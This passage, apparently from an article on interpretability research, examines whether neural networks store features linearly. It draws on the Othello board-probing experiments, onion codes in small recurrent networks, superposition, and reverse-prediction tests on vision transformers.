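This needs no gradient descent, and the same vector works whichever player moves next. They also tried erasing a disc by adding the tile's "empty" vector. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves, counted as in the original experiment.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent through the MLP probe | Adding the linear probe's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
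| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two methods flip discs about equally well, so comparing their success rates doesn't favour the linear account. The stronger evidence is that pushing the activations in one fixed direction works at all. If the network had stored ownership in a complicated nonlinear form, this edit would probably have produced a meaningless vector in many positions.

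The worked example also explains why the edits through the MLP probe succeeded. To turn a black disc white, the gradient lowers *m* if Black is to move and raises it if White is. Either way, the edit changes which player owns the disc, and the network then predicts moves that fit the new ownership.

The gradient also pushes on *p*, which would change the colour of every disc on the board. This push must have had little effect, or there would have been far more errors. One possible reason is that the two values of *p* are further apart in the activations than those of *m*. If they were ten times as far apart, the edit would shift *p* by only a hundredth as much as *m*, relative to their ranges.

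Li and colleagues were right that the network computed the board and used it. But their edits could not show that it stored the board nonlinearly, since changing a disc's owner in a linear representation has the same effect. The network did the difficult part, tracking who owns every disc through dozens of flips, and the probe only converted ownership to colour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still introduces the experiment with the caution that the probe, not the model, may have computed the board.

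### Can any code be made linear by relabelling?

It is tempting to conclude that the network's representation was linear all along and that Li and colleagues had simply asked for the wrong property. Nanda and colleagues are more careful. Like Elhage and colleagues, they point out that linearity depends on which variable one has in mind. Their example is a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects, which Newton's law gives as

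*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *d*²

Suppose one of its neurons holds the value *d*². We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity the law requires. Nanda and colleagues suggest that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

The Othello case differs somewhat from this example. Distance and squared distance contain the same information, and over a narrow range a linear probe trained on one would do quite well on the other. A disc's colour and its owner are separate properties, and neither can be inferred from the other without knowing whose turn it is. Changing the labels therefore replaced one property with another rather than just rescaling it.

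If researchers could choose any labels they liked, the linear representation hypothesis would be trivially true, because every weighted sum of a network's activations measures some property of the input. No result from an MLP probe could count against it. An MLP probe starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so whenever one succeeded, a defender of the hypothesis could call those sums the network's real features and say that the probe only combined them.

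The relabelling in Othello has much better support than that. The labels follow from the rules, which are the same for both players, and Nanda saw them in the behaviour of a neuron before training a probe on them. They also led to a prediction that could have failed, that adding one fixed vector would change which player owns a disc in any position. Chris Olah's reported prediction was vaguer, but he made it before anyone had found the answer.

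Lee, Canby and colleagues recommend testing a claim about one particular label, such as the claim that the sixth layer of this network represents "mine" and "yours" as directions. That claim would have been false if the network had stored only black and white as directions, because ownership is the product of colour and *p*, just as colour is the product of ownership and *p*. The linear probe for relative labels would then have failed instead of the one for colour.

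A linear probe's failure is much harder to interpret when nobody finds better labels. The Othello result gives a reason to keep looking for them, especially when the property varies systematically with something else in the input, as colour does with the turn. But a defender of the hypothesis can always suggest that the right labels haven't been found yet, and an unsuccessful search can't refute this. Othello is therefore weaker evidence for the strong form of the hypothesis than it may seem, because it removed the best-known counterexample without showing that every apparent counterexample has a similar explanation.

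### How the network computes and reads ownership

The network's attention heads provide more evidence for the relative labels. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that attend only to the player's own moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers of their network were of these two types. Such a head attends to every second move, counting back from the current one. To select these moves, it only has to compare whether an earlier move number and the current one are both odd or both even, regardless of which colour is playing. An attention score can make this comparison because it is a sum of products. The heads therefore separate the moves into mine and yours as they collect them.

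A transformer computes the board position separately after each move, from the whole list of moves so far, so relative labels require no extra computation. They would be awkward for a program that updates a board move by move, because "mine" and "yours" swap at every turn.

Whether a tile is empty is the simplest part of the board state, and the network computes it almost at once. A linear probe told empty tiles from full ones with 76.8% accuracy from the embedding and 98.9% after the first layer's attention heads, which copy information about earlier moves into the current position in the sequence. Nanda and colleagues found that the vectors these heads write for a played tile had an average cosine similarity of −0.86 with the probe's "empty" vector for that tile. A similarity of −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, so "empty" roughly means that no move has been played there.

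They also found that the network represents which discs the latest move flipped. Linear probes for this property reached an F1 score of 97.1% (F1 accounts for both missed flips and false alarms). When they subtracted the "flipped" vector for one of those discs, the network mostly predicted moves as if the disc had not flipped, averaging 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit.

Individual neurons handle some of the flips. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a second-layer neuron from earlier work by Lin and colleagues (2024). If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are full, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" (the player who has just moved). This rule does not depend on the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it must be wrong in some positions, and other neurons presumably correct it. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network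 had learned a bag of heuristics. The accurate board that a linear probe finds in the later layers may therefore be the sum of many rough rules rather than the output of a general procedure for flipping discs.

The later layers use the board to find legal moves. To see how many neurons do this in a simple way, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fitted a small decision tree to each one. A tree predicts how strongly a neuron responds using up to four successive yes/no tests, such as whether a certain tile is "mine", or whether the last move flipped it or was played there. In the sixth layer, such trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The study did not fit trees with absolute colours for comparison, but those would usually need another test for whose turn it was.

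The researchers also switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one pattern that makes a move legal. For the 48 tiles outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe. But in most positions the move kept a substantial part of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

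### Where the network does not use the board

The linear probes also recover the board even when the network does not seem to use it. Hazineh and colleagues trained several smaller networks. Even one with a single layer and a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe recovered about as much of the board from its activations as from the first layer of a larger network. But editing the board in a one-layer network's activations did not change its predictions as expected, while such edits did work in a network with four layers and one head per layer.

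In their eight-layer network, edits at a single layer worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although the linear probes there were 99.5% accurate. The network has probably used the board to choose its moves by then, and the information remains in the residual stream. A linear probe can therefore find a property that the network no longer uses.

Hazineh and colleagues' edits also worked less well late in the game, and the researchers suggest that the network then relies on simpler statistics. Nanda and colleagues found partial support for this. From about the thirtieth move on, the network sometimes settled on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became correct, and this became more common as the game went on. With few empty tiles left, knowing that a tile is empty and has certain neighbours may be enough to predict a legal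 move. Yet Nanda and colleagues' own edits still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. They changed every layer, while Hazineh and colleagues changed only one, which may explain the difference. The network seems to use the board late in the game too, but along with shortcuts.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, give another reason not to equate a decodable board with an understanding of the game. They cite Vafa and colleagues' finding that the network trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that a network can predict legal moves and encode the board almost perfectly while still memorising sequences. The championship network is a poor example of that, since 5% of its predictions were illegal and the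 best MLP probes were wrong on more than 9% of tiles. The network trained on random games did not show the same inconsistency, and all the successful linear edits in Othello described here used or copied that network.

### Other networks and other games

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a language model on real chess games. Linear probes recovered the board from its activations, and edits based on those probes changed its moves accordingly. Linear board representations are therefore not unique to Othello, and they don't require training on millions of random games, which are unusually clean data.

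*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) kept the Othello board but changed the rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, a move deletes trapped discs, and a player may move to any tile next to one of their own discs. Linear probes that labelled tiles as mine, yours or empty worked in every variant. Chawla and colleagues also trained single networks on two games at once. With a probe trained on one game, they could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as with that game's own probe, so the network apparently uses one representation for both.

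Another experiment tested whether the directions depend on the names of the tiles. The rules stayed the same, but a scrambled vocabulary replaced the usual tokens. In a network trained on both versions, the probe vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.03. Applying a single rotation to the whole space at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors treated the same way. The network had learned nearly the same arrangement of directions for both versions, but in different orientations.

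In all of these variants, the rules still treat the two players alike. If networks use relative labels because one set of neurons can then serve both players, absolute colours should be more useful in a game with different rules for Black and White. A network trained on such a game might store black and white as directions, alone or alongside relative labels, so training one would be a good test of the explanation.

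Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how the information is arranged as a whole. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After this alignment, the average cosine similarity was between 0.69 and 0.97, depending on the pair of models and the method. They consider this stronger evidence that the models represent the board than the earlier probing results.

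That seems doubtful. The aligned models had each seen only 20,000 games, and when trained on that many random games, 24 to 38% of the moves they predicted were illegal. Models that make so many errors are unlikely to all represent the board accurately, so their activations must be similar partly for other reasons, such as the number of moves played. The comparison also used the last layer, where activations would be somewhat similar just because the models make similar predictions. And a high cosine similarity doesn't show which labels the models use, though the labels determined whether linear probes could read the board.

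A list of directions also leaves something out. A linear probe for the board has three vectors for each of the 64 tiles, or 192 in total, and treats them as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure among them. Their probe learns one vector *r* for each tile and one vector *f* for each label (mine, yours or empty), and it uses a linear map *M* to turn the activation vector *x* into a matrix. The score for a tile and a label is

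score = *r*ᵀ *M*(*x*) *f*

With vectors of length 52 for the tiles and 2 for the labels, this probe was about 99% accurate. It has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Part of that saving comes from the labels rather than the network, because two vectors per tile are enough to distinguish three labels. A linear probe reduced in this way would have 65,536 weights, and this probe has about 14% fewer. The arrangement of the learned tile vectors is more interesting, because it reflects the rows and columns of the board although the network never saw one. Edits based on this probe also worked, with errors close to zero even when they changed several tiles at once.

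Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that the separate directions may be projections of a richer structure. The code is still linear, because *r* and *f* are fixed for any given tile and label, which makes the score a weighted sum of the activations. But a linear probe can be almost perfectly accurate on every tile and still fail to show how the network organises the tiles in relation to one another.

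## Small networks whose codes a linear probe cannot read

New labels made the Othello board linearly decodable, but no such relabelling is known for a code that Csordás, Manning and colleagues found in small networks trained to repeat a list of tokens (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). Neither linear nor MLP probes could recover the list from the network's activations. The labels are unlikely to be the problem, because the network has to output the tokens themselves.

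### Storing a list in one vector

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single activation vector, its state, after each one. Unlike a transformer, it cannot look back at the vectors of earlier tokens. Csordás and colleagues gave their networks between one and nine tokens, each drawn at random from a set of 30, followed by a marker. The network then had to output the same tokens in the same order, so its state at the marker had to contain the whole list. While producing the list, the network received each token it output as its next input.

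The networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs, which update the state as follows:

*h*_new = (1 − *z*) · *h*_old + *z* · *u*

Here *u* is a proposed new state, computed from the latest token and the old state. The gate *z* has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. A closed gate (0) keeps the old number, and an open gate (1) replaces it with the corresponding number from *u*.

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that the state had a separate set of directions for each position in the list. They searched for a rotation of the state after which some coordinates held the first token, others the second, and so on. To test the result, they copied the coordinates for chosen positions from the network's run on one list into its run on another, and checked whether the tokens at exactly those positions changed in the output. They then repeated the search for pairs of neighbouring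 tokens. Storing pairs would suit a network that receives its own output as input, because it could use the token it has just produced to find the next one.

The table gives the percentage of lists that each network repeated without error, and the percentage of edits that produced exactly the intended output. The last column covers a third kind of edit, which changes a token at a scale set by its position.

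| Numbers in the state | Lists repeated | Edit: directions for each position | Edit: directions for each pair | Edit: scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The first guess was right for the largest networks, and the second also worked for medium-sized ones. Neither worked for the two smallest, even though those networks did the task almost perfectly.

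The idea for the third edit came from how the gates behaved. In a network with 1,024 numbers in its state, different gates closed abruptly at different times, and each group of numbers kept the last values stored there. In a network with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the small networks mark a token's position by the size of its vector. They call this an onion representation because later tokens lie in layers under the earlier ones.

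To edit such a state, they learned one vector *E* for each token and a scale *s*ⱼ for each position *j*, and replaced a token by adding the scaled difference:

*h*′ = *h* + *s*ⱼ · (*E*_new − *E*_old)

This produced the intended list 87% of the time in networks with 64 numbers. Without the exponential decay in the scales, it did so only 21% of the time.

### Reading three tokens from two numbers

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model of the onion code in which each token's scale is 0.4 times that of the previous one. The code works even in a state of two numbers. Suppose there are three possible tokens, with the vectors *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 1) and *c* = (−1, 0). The list *b*, *c*, *b* then has the state

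1 · (0, 1) + 0.4 · (−1, 0) + 0.16 · (0, 1) = (−0.4, 1.16)

To decode it, the network computes a weighted sum for each token, using that token's vector as the weights, and outputs the token with the highest sum. It then subtracts that token's vector at its known scale and repeats.

| Step | State | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of *c* | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.4, 1.16) | −0.4 | 1.16 | 0.4 | *b* | 1 · *b* |
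| 2 | (−0.4, 0.16) | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 | *c* | 0.4 · *c* |
| 3 | (0, 0.16) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | *b* | 0.16 · *b* |

The first token dominates because the scales of all the later ones add up to less than 1, however long the list is (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … is about 0.67). After each subtraction, the next token dominates for the same reason. Both occurrences of the token *b* lie in the same direction.

A linear probe can read the first token from the original state but not the second. Consider only the lists of two tokens made from *a* and *c*. The second number in the state is always zero, and the first is:

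| List | First number in the state | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| *c*, *c* | −1.4 | *c* |
| *c*, *a* | −0.6 | *a* |
| *a*, *c* | 0.6 | *c* |
| *a*, *a* | 1.4 | *a* |

The second token changes three times as the number rises, but a linear probe's prediction can change only once. An MLP probe's prediction can change more often, but each hidden unit adds only one bend to the probe's output. The third token changes seven times and the ninth 511 times, so a probe with one hidden layer would need at least 510 hidden units for the ninth token alone. It would also have to distinguish states that differ by as little as 0.0013. The step-by-step decoder needs only one simple classifier, applied nine times.

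### Which probes succeeded

Probing the trained networks gave the same result. Csordás and colleagues tried five kinds of probe on the state that holds the list. For comparison, they trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own output while repeating the list. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, for networks whose state has 64 numbers.

| Probe | Network trained with its output fed back | Network trained without |
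|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 89 |
| MLP | 4 | 95 |
| GRU without its output fed back | 25 | 98 |
| Onion probe | 97 | 96 |
| GRU with its output fed back | 98 | 100 |

The linear and MLP probes predicted the whole list at once. The onion probe applied a small MLP to the state, subtracted the predicted token at a learned scale, and applied the same MLP again. Predicting one token at a time was not enough by itself, since the GRU probe without feedback also did this and reached only 25%. The two probes that succeeded on the onion code both used each decoded token to decode the next.

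A score of 1% is lower than the one in 30 expected from guessing a single token, so the scores must count a list as correct only if every token is. The linear probe may well have identified the first token almost every time, because the network's output layer is linear and each token therefore has to be linearly decodable by the time the network outputs it. Only the tokens further down the list can't be decoded by a linear probe.

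The comparison networks show that a state of 64 numbers can hold the list in a mostly linear form, so lack of room did not force the small networks to use an onion code. When a network could use its own output to remove one token at a time, it learned a code that required this step-by-step removal. In modular division, reading the representation with an MLP head similarly allowed a code that linear probes mostly missed.

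A failed MLP probe is therefore weaker evidence of absence than it might seem. The small networks' states contained the list, since the networks went on to repeat it, but a researcher who tried only the two standard probes would have concluded that it was not there. Nonlinear codes can also need very different probes, since an MLP with two hidden units can read an XOR but the onion code needs a probe with a loop.

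### Is the onion code really nonlinear?

Whether the onion code is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. Lee et al. and Barez et al. both list it as one, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites it as evidence that the strong form is false for some models.

A month before the paper appeared, Chris Olah proposed a definition of linear representation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Other researchers had recently found circular features in language models, and Olah wanted to separate the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly. Under his definition, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a more intense feature has a proportionally longer vector. Olah wrote that if representations were not linear in this sense, it would be "back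 to the drawing board" for many questions. Csordás and colleagues quote this remark to explain why their result matters.

The onion code approximately meets the first condition. The state is close to a sum of token vectors, which is why adding a vector can replace a token. But it fails the second condition, because multiplying a token's vector by 0.4 in the toy model moves the token to the next position rather than making it less intense.

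The code looks more linear if we treat each combination of token and position as a separate yes/no feature. "*c* in second place" then has the fixed vector 0.4 · *c*, and the state is the sum of the vectors of the features present. The code therefore meets Garg and colleagues' definition of linear representation, although most of the features are not linearly accessible. The onion code is a clear counterexample to the claims that every feature has its own direction and that a linear probe can read every feature. It is a less clear counterexample to the claim that activations are sums of feature vectors. It would also fail a third condition that Olah considered, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity approximately, but Olah was not confident that this condition belonged in the definition.

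It is also uncertain how common such codes are. Csordás and colleagues studied one task and one type of network, and only the smallest networks relied on the onion code. Items stored in this code can be read only in a fixed order, which suits repeating a list but not looking up an arbitrary item. The code is less useful in a transformer, where attention can fetch earlier tokens directly. But Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models also have to fit a huge number of features into a relatively small residual stream, which might favour similar compression. They suspect that onion codes can arise in transformers but did not test this.

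The edits alone would not have identified the code either, because scale-based edits also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, where each position had its own directions. The evidence for an onion code in the small networks is that scale-based edits succeeded and every linear method failed. That failure is informative because the search for directions worked on the comparison networks with 64 numbers, where edits to pairs succeeded 95% of the time.

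### Linear codes with too little room

A linear probe can also fail on a code that is linear by any of these definitions. This happens under superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Superposition works because only a few features are active on any one input. But a probe for one feature also partly responds to every other active feature whose direction overlaps with the probe's. This is called interference.

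Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest case, two features in one dimension. One way to store them is

*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the features' strengths, each zero or positive. If the features are rarely active together, ReLU(*h*) almost always equals *f*₁ and ReLU(−*h*) almost always equals *f*₂. As they become rarer, the share of each feature's variance that such a decoder explains approaches 100%. The best linear decoder explains only half, because *f*₂ contributes as much to the variance of *h* as *f*₁ does.

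In this case a linear probe could still tell whether the first feature is active, since *h* is then usually positive. With five features in a plane, even that becomes impossible. Suppose their directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0.31, 0.95), *d*₃ = (−0.81, 0.59), *d*₄ = (−0.81, −0.59), *d*₅ = (0.31, −0.95)

Exactly one feature is active on each input, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and the activation vector is that strength times the feature's direction. This satisfies the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a linear probe has to detect whether feature 1 is active. At strength 0.2, feature 1 produces the point (0.2, 0). The point halfway between *d*₂ and *d*₅ is (0.31, 0), and the point halfway between *d*₃ and *d*₄ is (−0.81, 0). Since (0.2, 0) lies between these midpoints, it is inside the convex hull of *d*₂, *d*₃, *d*₄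 and *d*₅. Any straight line that puts those four points on its "no" side also puts (0.2, 0) there.

The best a line can do is to answer "yes" when the first number is above 0.31, which misses feature 1 whenever its strength is below 0.31. If the strengths are evenly spread, that is 14% of the cases in which feature 1 is active. A nonlinear probe can avoid these errors by using the angle instead. Feature 1 is active exactly when the vector points within 36 degrees of *d*₁, which is when

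0.73 · ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(*x*₂) − ReLU(−*x*₂) > 0

An MLP probe with three hidden units can compute this, so it succeeds where the linear probe fails. The network still stored the feature as a direction, and the MLP probe did not create a new property by combining the feature with anything else.

The result depends on how the researcher sets up the probe. A linear probe that chooses among all five features would make no mistakes, because the active feature's direction always gives the highest weighted sum. Comparing the five sums amounts to reading the angle. But this requires knowing all five features and having only one active at a time, and researchers usually probe for a single property and know few of the others. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls superposition linear when a linear decoder can recover the features and non-linear when only a nonlinear decoder can.

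### How much room linear decoding needs

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions it takes to avoid the problem. Suppose a layer stores *m* features, of which at most *k* are active on any input. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements, show that a nonlinear decoder needs a number of dimensions proportional to

*k* · log(*m*/*k*)

Garg and colleagues prove that if linear probes have to recover every feature to within a small error on every possible input, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as *k*², where *k* is the number of features active at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas for linear and nonlinear decoders to a million features with 100 active at once. The nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000. A typical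 transformer has 4,096, which is between the two. Both estimates are rough because they leave out unknown constant factors.

They also describe the worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 active features all interfered with a probe in the same direction, their total interference would be about 1.6, more than the signal from a feature of strength 1. But on most inputs the positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, leaving a total of about 0.16. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that, for any fixed set of active features, linear decoding works with high probability in a number of dimensions proportional to *k* · log *m*, without the square. So a transformer might have enough dimensions for linear probes to work on most inputs, even if they fail on some combinations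 of features.

### Testing probes on new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested linear probes on artificial data with known features. They generated activation vectors as sums of random directions, with more features than dimensions, and trained probes to predict whether feature 1's strength exceeded 0.5. When feature 1 was active, the other active features came from one half of the feature list in the training data and from the other half in the test data.

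Such a change can expose errors that don't appear on the training data. Suppose three features share a plane, and feature 1 always appears together with feature 2 during training. A probe for feature 1 can then do well by relying partly on feature 2. If feature 1 later appears with feature 3, the same weights give wrong answers.

For comparison, the researchers used sparse coding, a nonlinear method that runs a separate search for each activation vector to find a few directions whose weighted sum reproduces it. They then trained a linear classifier on those weights.

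| Method | Accuracy on new combinations (%) |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding with the true directions | about 97 |
| Sparse coding with learned directions, up to 500 features | 92 |
| Linear probe on the activations, up to 500 features | 83 |

The first method had the same restricted training data as the linear probe and was still 97% accurate, so the missing combinations can't by themselves explain the probe's errors. It was just as accurate with 10,000 features, but it needs the true directions, which nobody knows for a real network. Learning the directions from the activations worked only when there were few features. With more features, sparse coding with learned directions was less accurate than the linear probe.

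Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, are nonlinear, but they had no consistent advantage over linear probes here either, mainly because they learned the wrong directions. They estimate all the strengths in a single pass through a network with one hidden layer. Replacing that pass with a step-by-step search over the same directions made little difference.

The way the small GRUs read their lists closely resembles matching pursuit, an older form of sparse coding. Matching pursuit picks the direction that best matches the vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. It removes everything in the chosen direction, while the GRU has to remove only one layer, since the same token may occur again later in the list.

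In real language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between linear probes and sparse coding. They compared the two on eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story. On Pythia-70M, linear probes were 92.2% accurate and sparse coding 92.4%. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, the figures were 95.6% and 95.8%. Interference therefore seems to have little effect on the accuracy of linear probes for properties like these. But the tasks did not involve new combinations of features, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural text that does.

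When only a nonlinear probe succeeds, a researcher can check the linear probe's errors for signs of interference. In the five-feature example, the linear probe errs only when the feature is weak, and it is still right on 97% of all inputs. If several features can be active at once, errors should also become more frequent as more of them are active. An XOR of two stored properties, such as disc colour in Othello, would instead keep a linear probe near chance however strongly the network represented those properties.

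## When a linear probe succeeds without a linear code

Superposition can make a linear probe miss a linear code. A linear probe may also read a property perfectly even though the activations don't store it along any direction.

For example, suppose one pixel in a row of five is on, and the property is its position, from 1 to 5. Position 2 has the vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and position 3 has (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A linear probe with weights (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) gives the position exactly. But no single direction corresponds to "further right". Moving the light from the first pixel to the second adds (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0), while moving it from the second to the third adds (0, −1, 1, 0, 0). A linear function that predicts the pixels from the position can explain at most 25% of their variance, and with 101 pixels it could explain only 1%. As with the onion code, whether the code counts as linear depends on what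 we take the features to be, because "the second pixel is on" does have its own direction.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. If *N* points each get a yes or a no, there are 2ᴺ possible labellings. Suppose the points have *d* dimensions and no special alignment (in a plane, no three of them on one line). A linear probe with a constant can then fit

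2 × [C(*N*−1, 0) + C(*N*−1, 1) + … + C(*N*−1, *d*)]

of the labellings, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For the four corners of a square this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16, and the two missing ones are the XOR and its opposite. Moving the points around in the plane only changes which two are missing. In three dimensions the sum gains another term, the total becomes 16, and the probe can fit the XOR as well.

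A linear probe can always fit *d* + 1 such points, whatever their labels, and it can fit half of all labellings of 2(*d* + 1) points. When the vectors have 5,120 numbers, it can fit about 99% of the labellings of 10,000 examples, so it would probably succeed even if the labels were coin tosses. Testing the probe on held-out examples reveals the problem, because it would predict coin-toss labels correctly only half the time.

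### Random features that carry over to new inputs

Held-out accuracy does not rule out random features as the reason a linear probe succeeds. Suppose a layer computes *d* nonlinear functions of the input with random, untrained weights. If *d* is large, a linear probe can use their outputs to predict almost any smooth property of the input, even on new inputs.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give a proof of this classical result. Imagine averaging over every random function *ψ* that the layer might have computed, with coefficients *β* chosen so that the average equals the property:

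*z*(*x*) = average of *β* · *ψ*(*x*)

The actual layer contains a random sample of *d* of these functions. If the probe multiplies each of them by its own *β* and divides the total by *d*, the result is a sample average, and like an opinion poll it gets more accurate as the sample grows. Its expected squared error is at most

*K*²*R*²/*d*

where *K* limits the size of the random functions and *R* measures how large the coefficients must be. *R* is small for a smooth property. For one that changes abruptly with small changes in the input, *R* may be so large that no realistic layer is wide enough. The colours on an Othello board seem to belong to this group, since linear probes on the untrained network did no better than coin-tossing. The proof also shows only that good weights exist, and a researcher still needs enough examples to find them.

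### Predicting the activations from the property

Kutluozen and colleagues wanted to distinguish properties that dominate a network's activations from properties that a probe can merely extract. They say that a network is a "linear world model" of some properties if its activation vector has the form

*f*(*x*) = *W z̃*(*x*) + *μ* + *ε*(*x*)

Here *z̃* lists the properties, rescaled so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Each column of *W* is the direction of one rescaled property, *μ* is a constant vector, and *ε* is everything else in the activations. This remainder must be uncorrelated with the properties, and its variance may be at most *σ*² times the variance the properties contribute, so the definition is strict when *σ*² is small.

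Defining a linear code as one that accounts for a large share of the variance requires much more than the linear representation hypothesis does. Even under the strong form of that hypothesis, a property could have its own fixed direction but contribute only a thousandth of the variance, because many other features contribute the rest. A network can therefore store the property linearly without meeting this definition.

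The paper proposes three tests. The first, reverse prediction, uses a linear function to predict the activations from the properties. The score is the share of the activations' variance that the function explains. Neuroscientists call this kind of regression brain encoding.

Suppose the vector has 100 coordinates with equal variance. Two of them each encode one property, and the other 98 each encode a different unrelated quantity. A linear probe reads both properties perfectly, but the reverse score is only 2%.

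A few properties can't explain more variance than the same number of leading principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues call the variance those components explain the ceiling, and also report each score as a share of it. Their next test rescales the leading components to equal variance and measures how much of each, on average, is a linear function of the properties. The last test, transfer, checks whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

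Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Decodability* that reverse prediction also helps with correlated properties. A probe for parts of speech might only recognise individual words, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech. Shen and colleagues therefore predict the activations from many properties at once and then leave one out. The increase in unexplained variance is what that property contributes beyond the others. In their experiments on text and speech models, syntax contributed something beyond word identity.

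### A random network and two trained ones

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried their tests on a simulation with two properties, each a random number between −1 and 1. The networks received 256 cosine waves computed from random combinations of the two numbers. One network kept its random weights, while the others were trained to produce the two numbers through a linear output, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

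Linear probes on the random network were almost perfect once it had about 100 units. At 1,024 units they couldn't distinguish it from the trained networks at all:

| Network with 1,024 units | Linear probe (*R*²) | Reverse score | Leading directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | close to 1 |

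Weight decay probably raises the reverse score because the output layer needs large weights to read a property from a direction with little variance. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training moves the properties into the directions with the most variance.

In theory, the random network's reverse score should approach zero as the network gets wider. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute the plateau near 0.2 to the limited width of the ReLU networks. The inputs may also have contributed, since the two numbers already explained 25% of the variance of the cosine waves.

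The other tests were less decisive at this width. The random network reached 0.71 on the leading directions, and it did nearly as well as the trained networks on transfer to more extreme values. The two trained networks had reverse scores of 0.78 and 0.99, although both computed the properties and used them for their output, so a lower reverse score doesn't mean that a network uses a property less.

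### Pretrained vision models

To test pretrained models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals at known positions. All six vision transformers they tested had higher reverse scores than their untrained copies. The table shows results for one, Meta's DINOv3-B/16, next to the same measurements on the pictures themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Activation vector | Linear probe (*R*²) | Reverse score | Share of the ceiling |
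|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, summary vector | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pretrained, summary vector | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Pretrained, average over image patches | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining produces much more structure than a random network has, but far less than a linear world model would. The comparison with the untrained copy supports this, but the last row makes the result less impressive. A linear probe reads the positions better from the pixels than from the pretrained model, and the pixels' reverse score is close to that of the model's summary vector. As in the row of five pixels, the positions were linearly decodable before any network processed the pictures. Pretraining may have preserved information that random weights scrambled.

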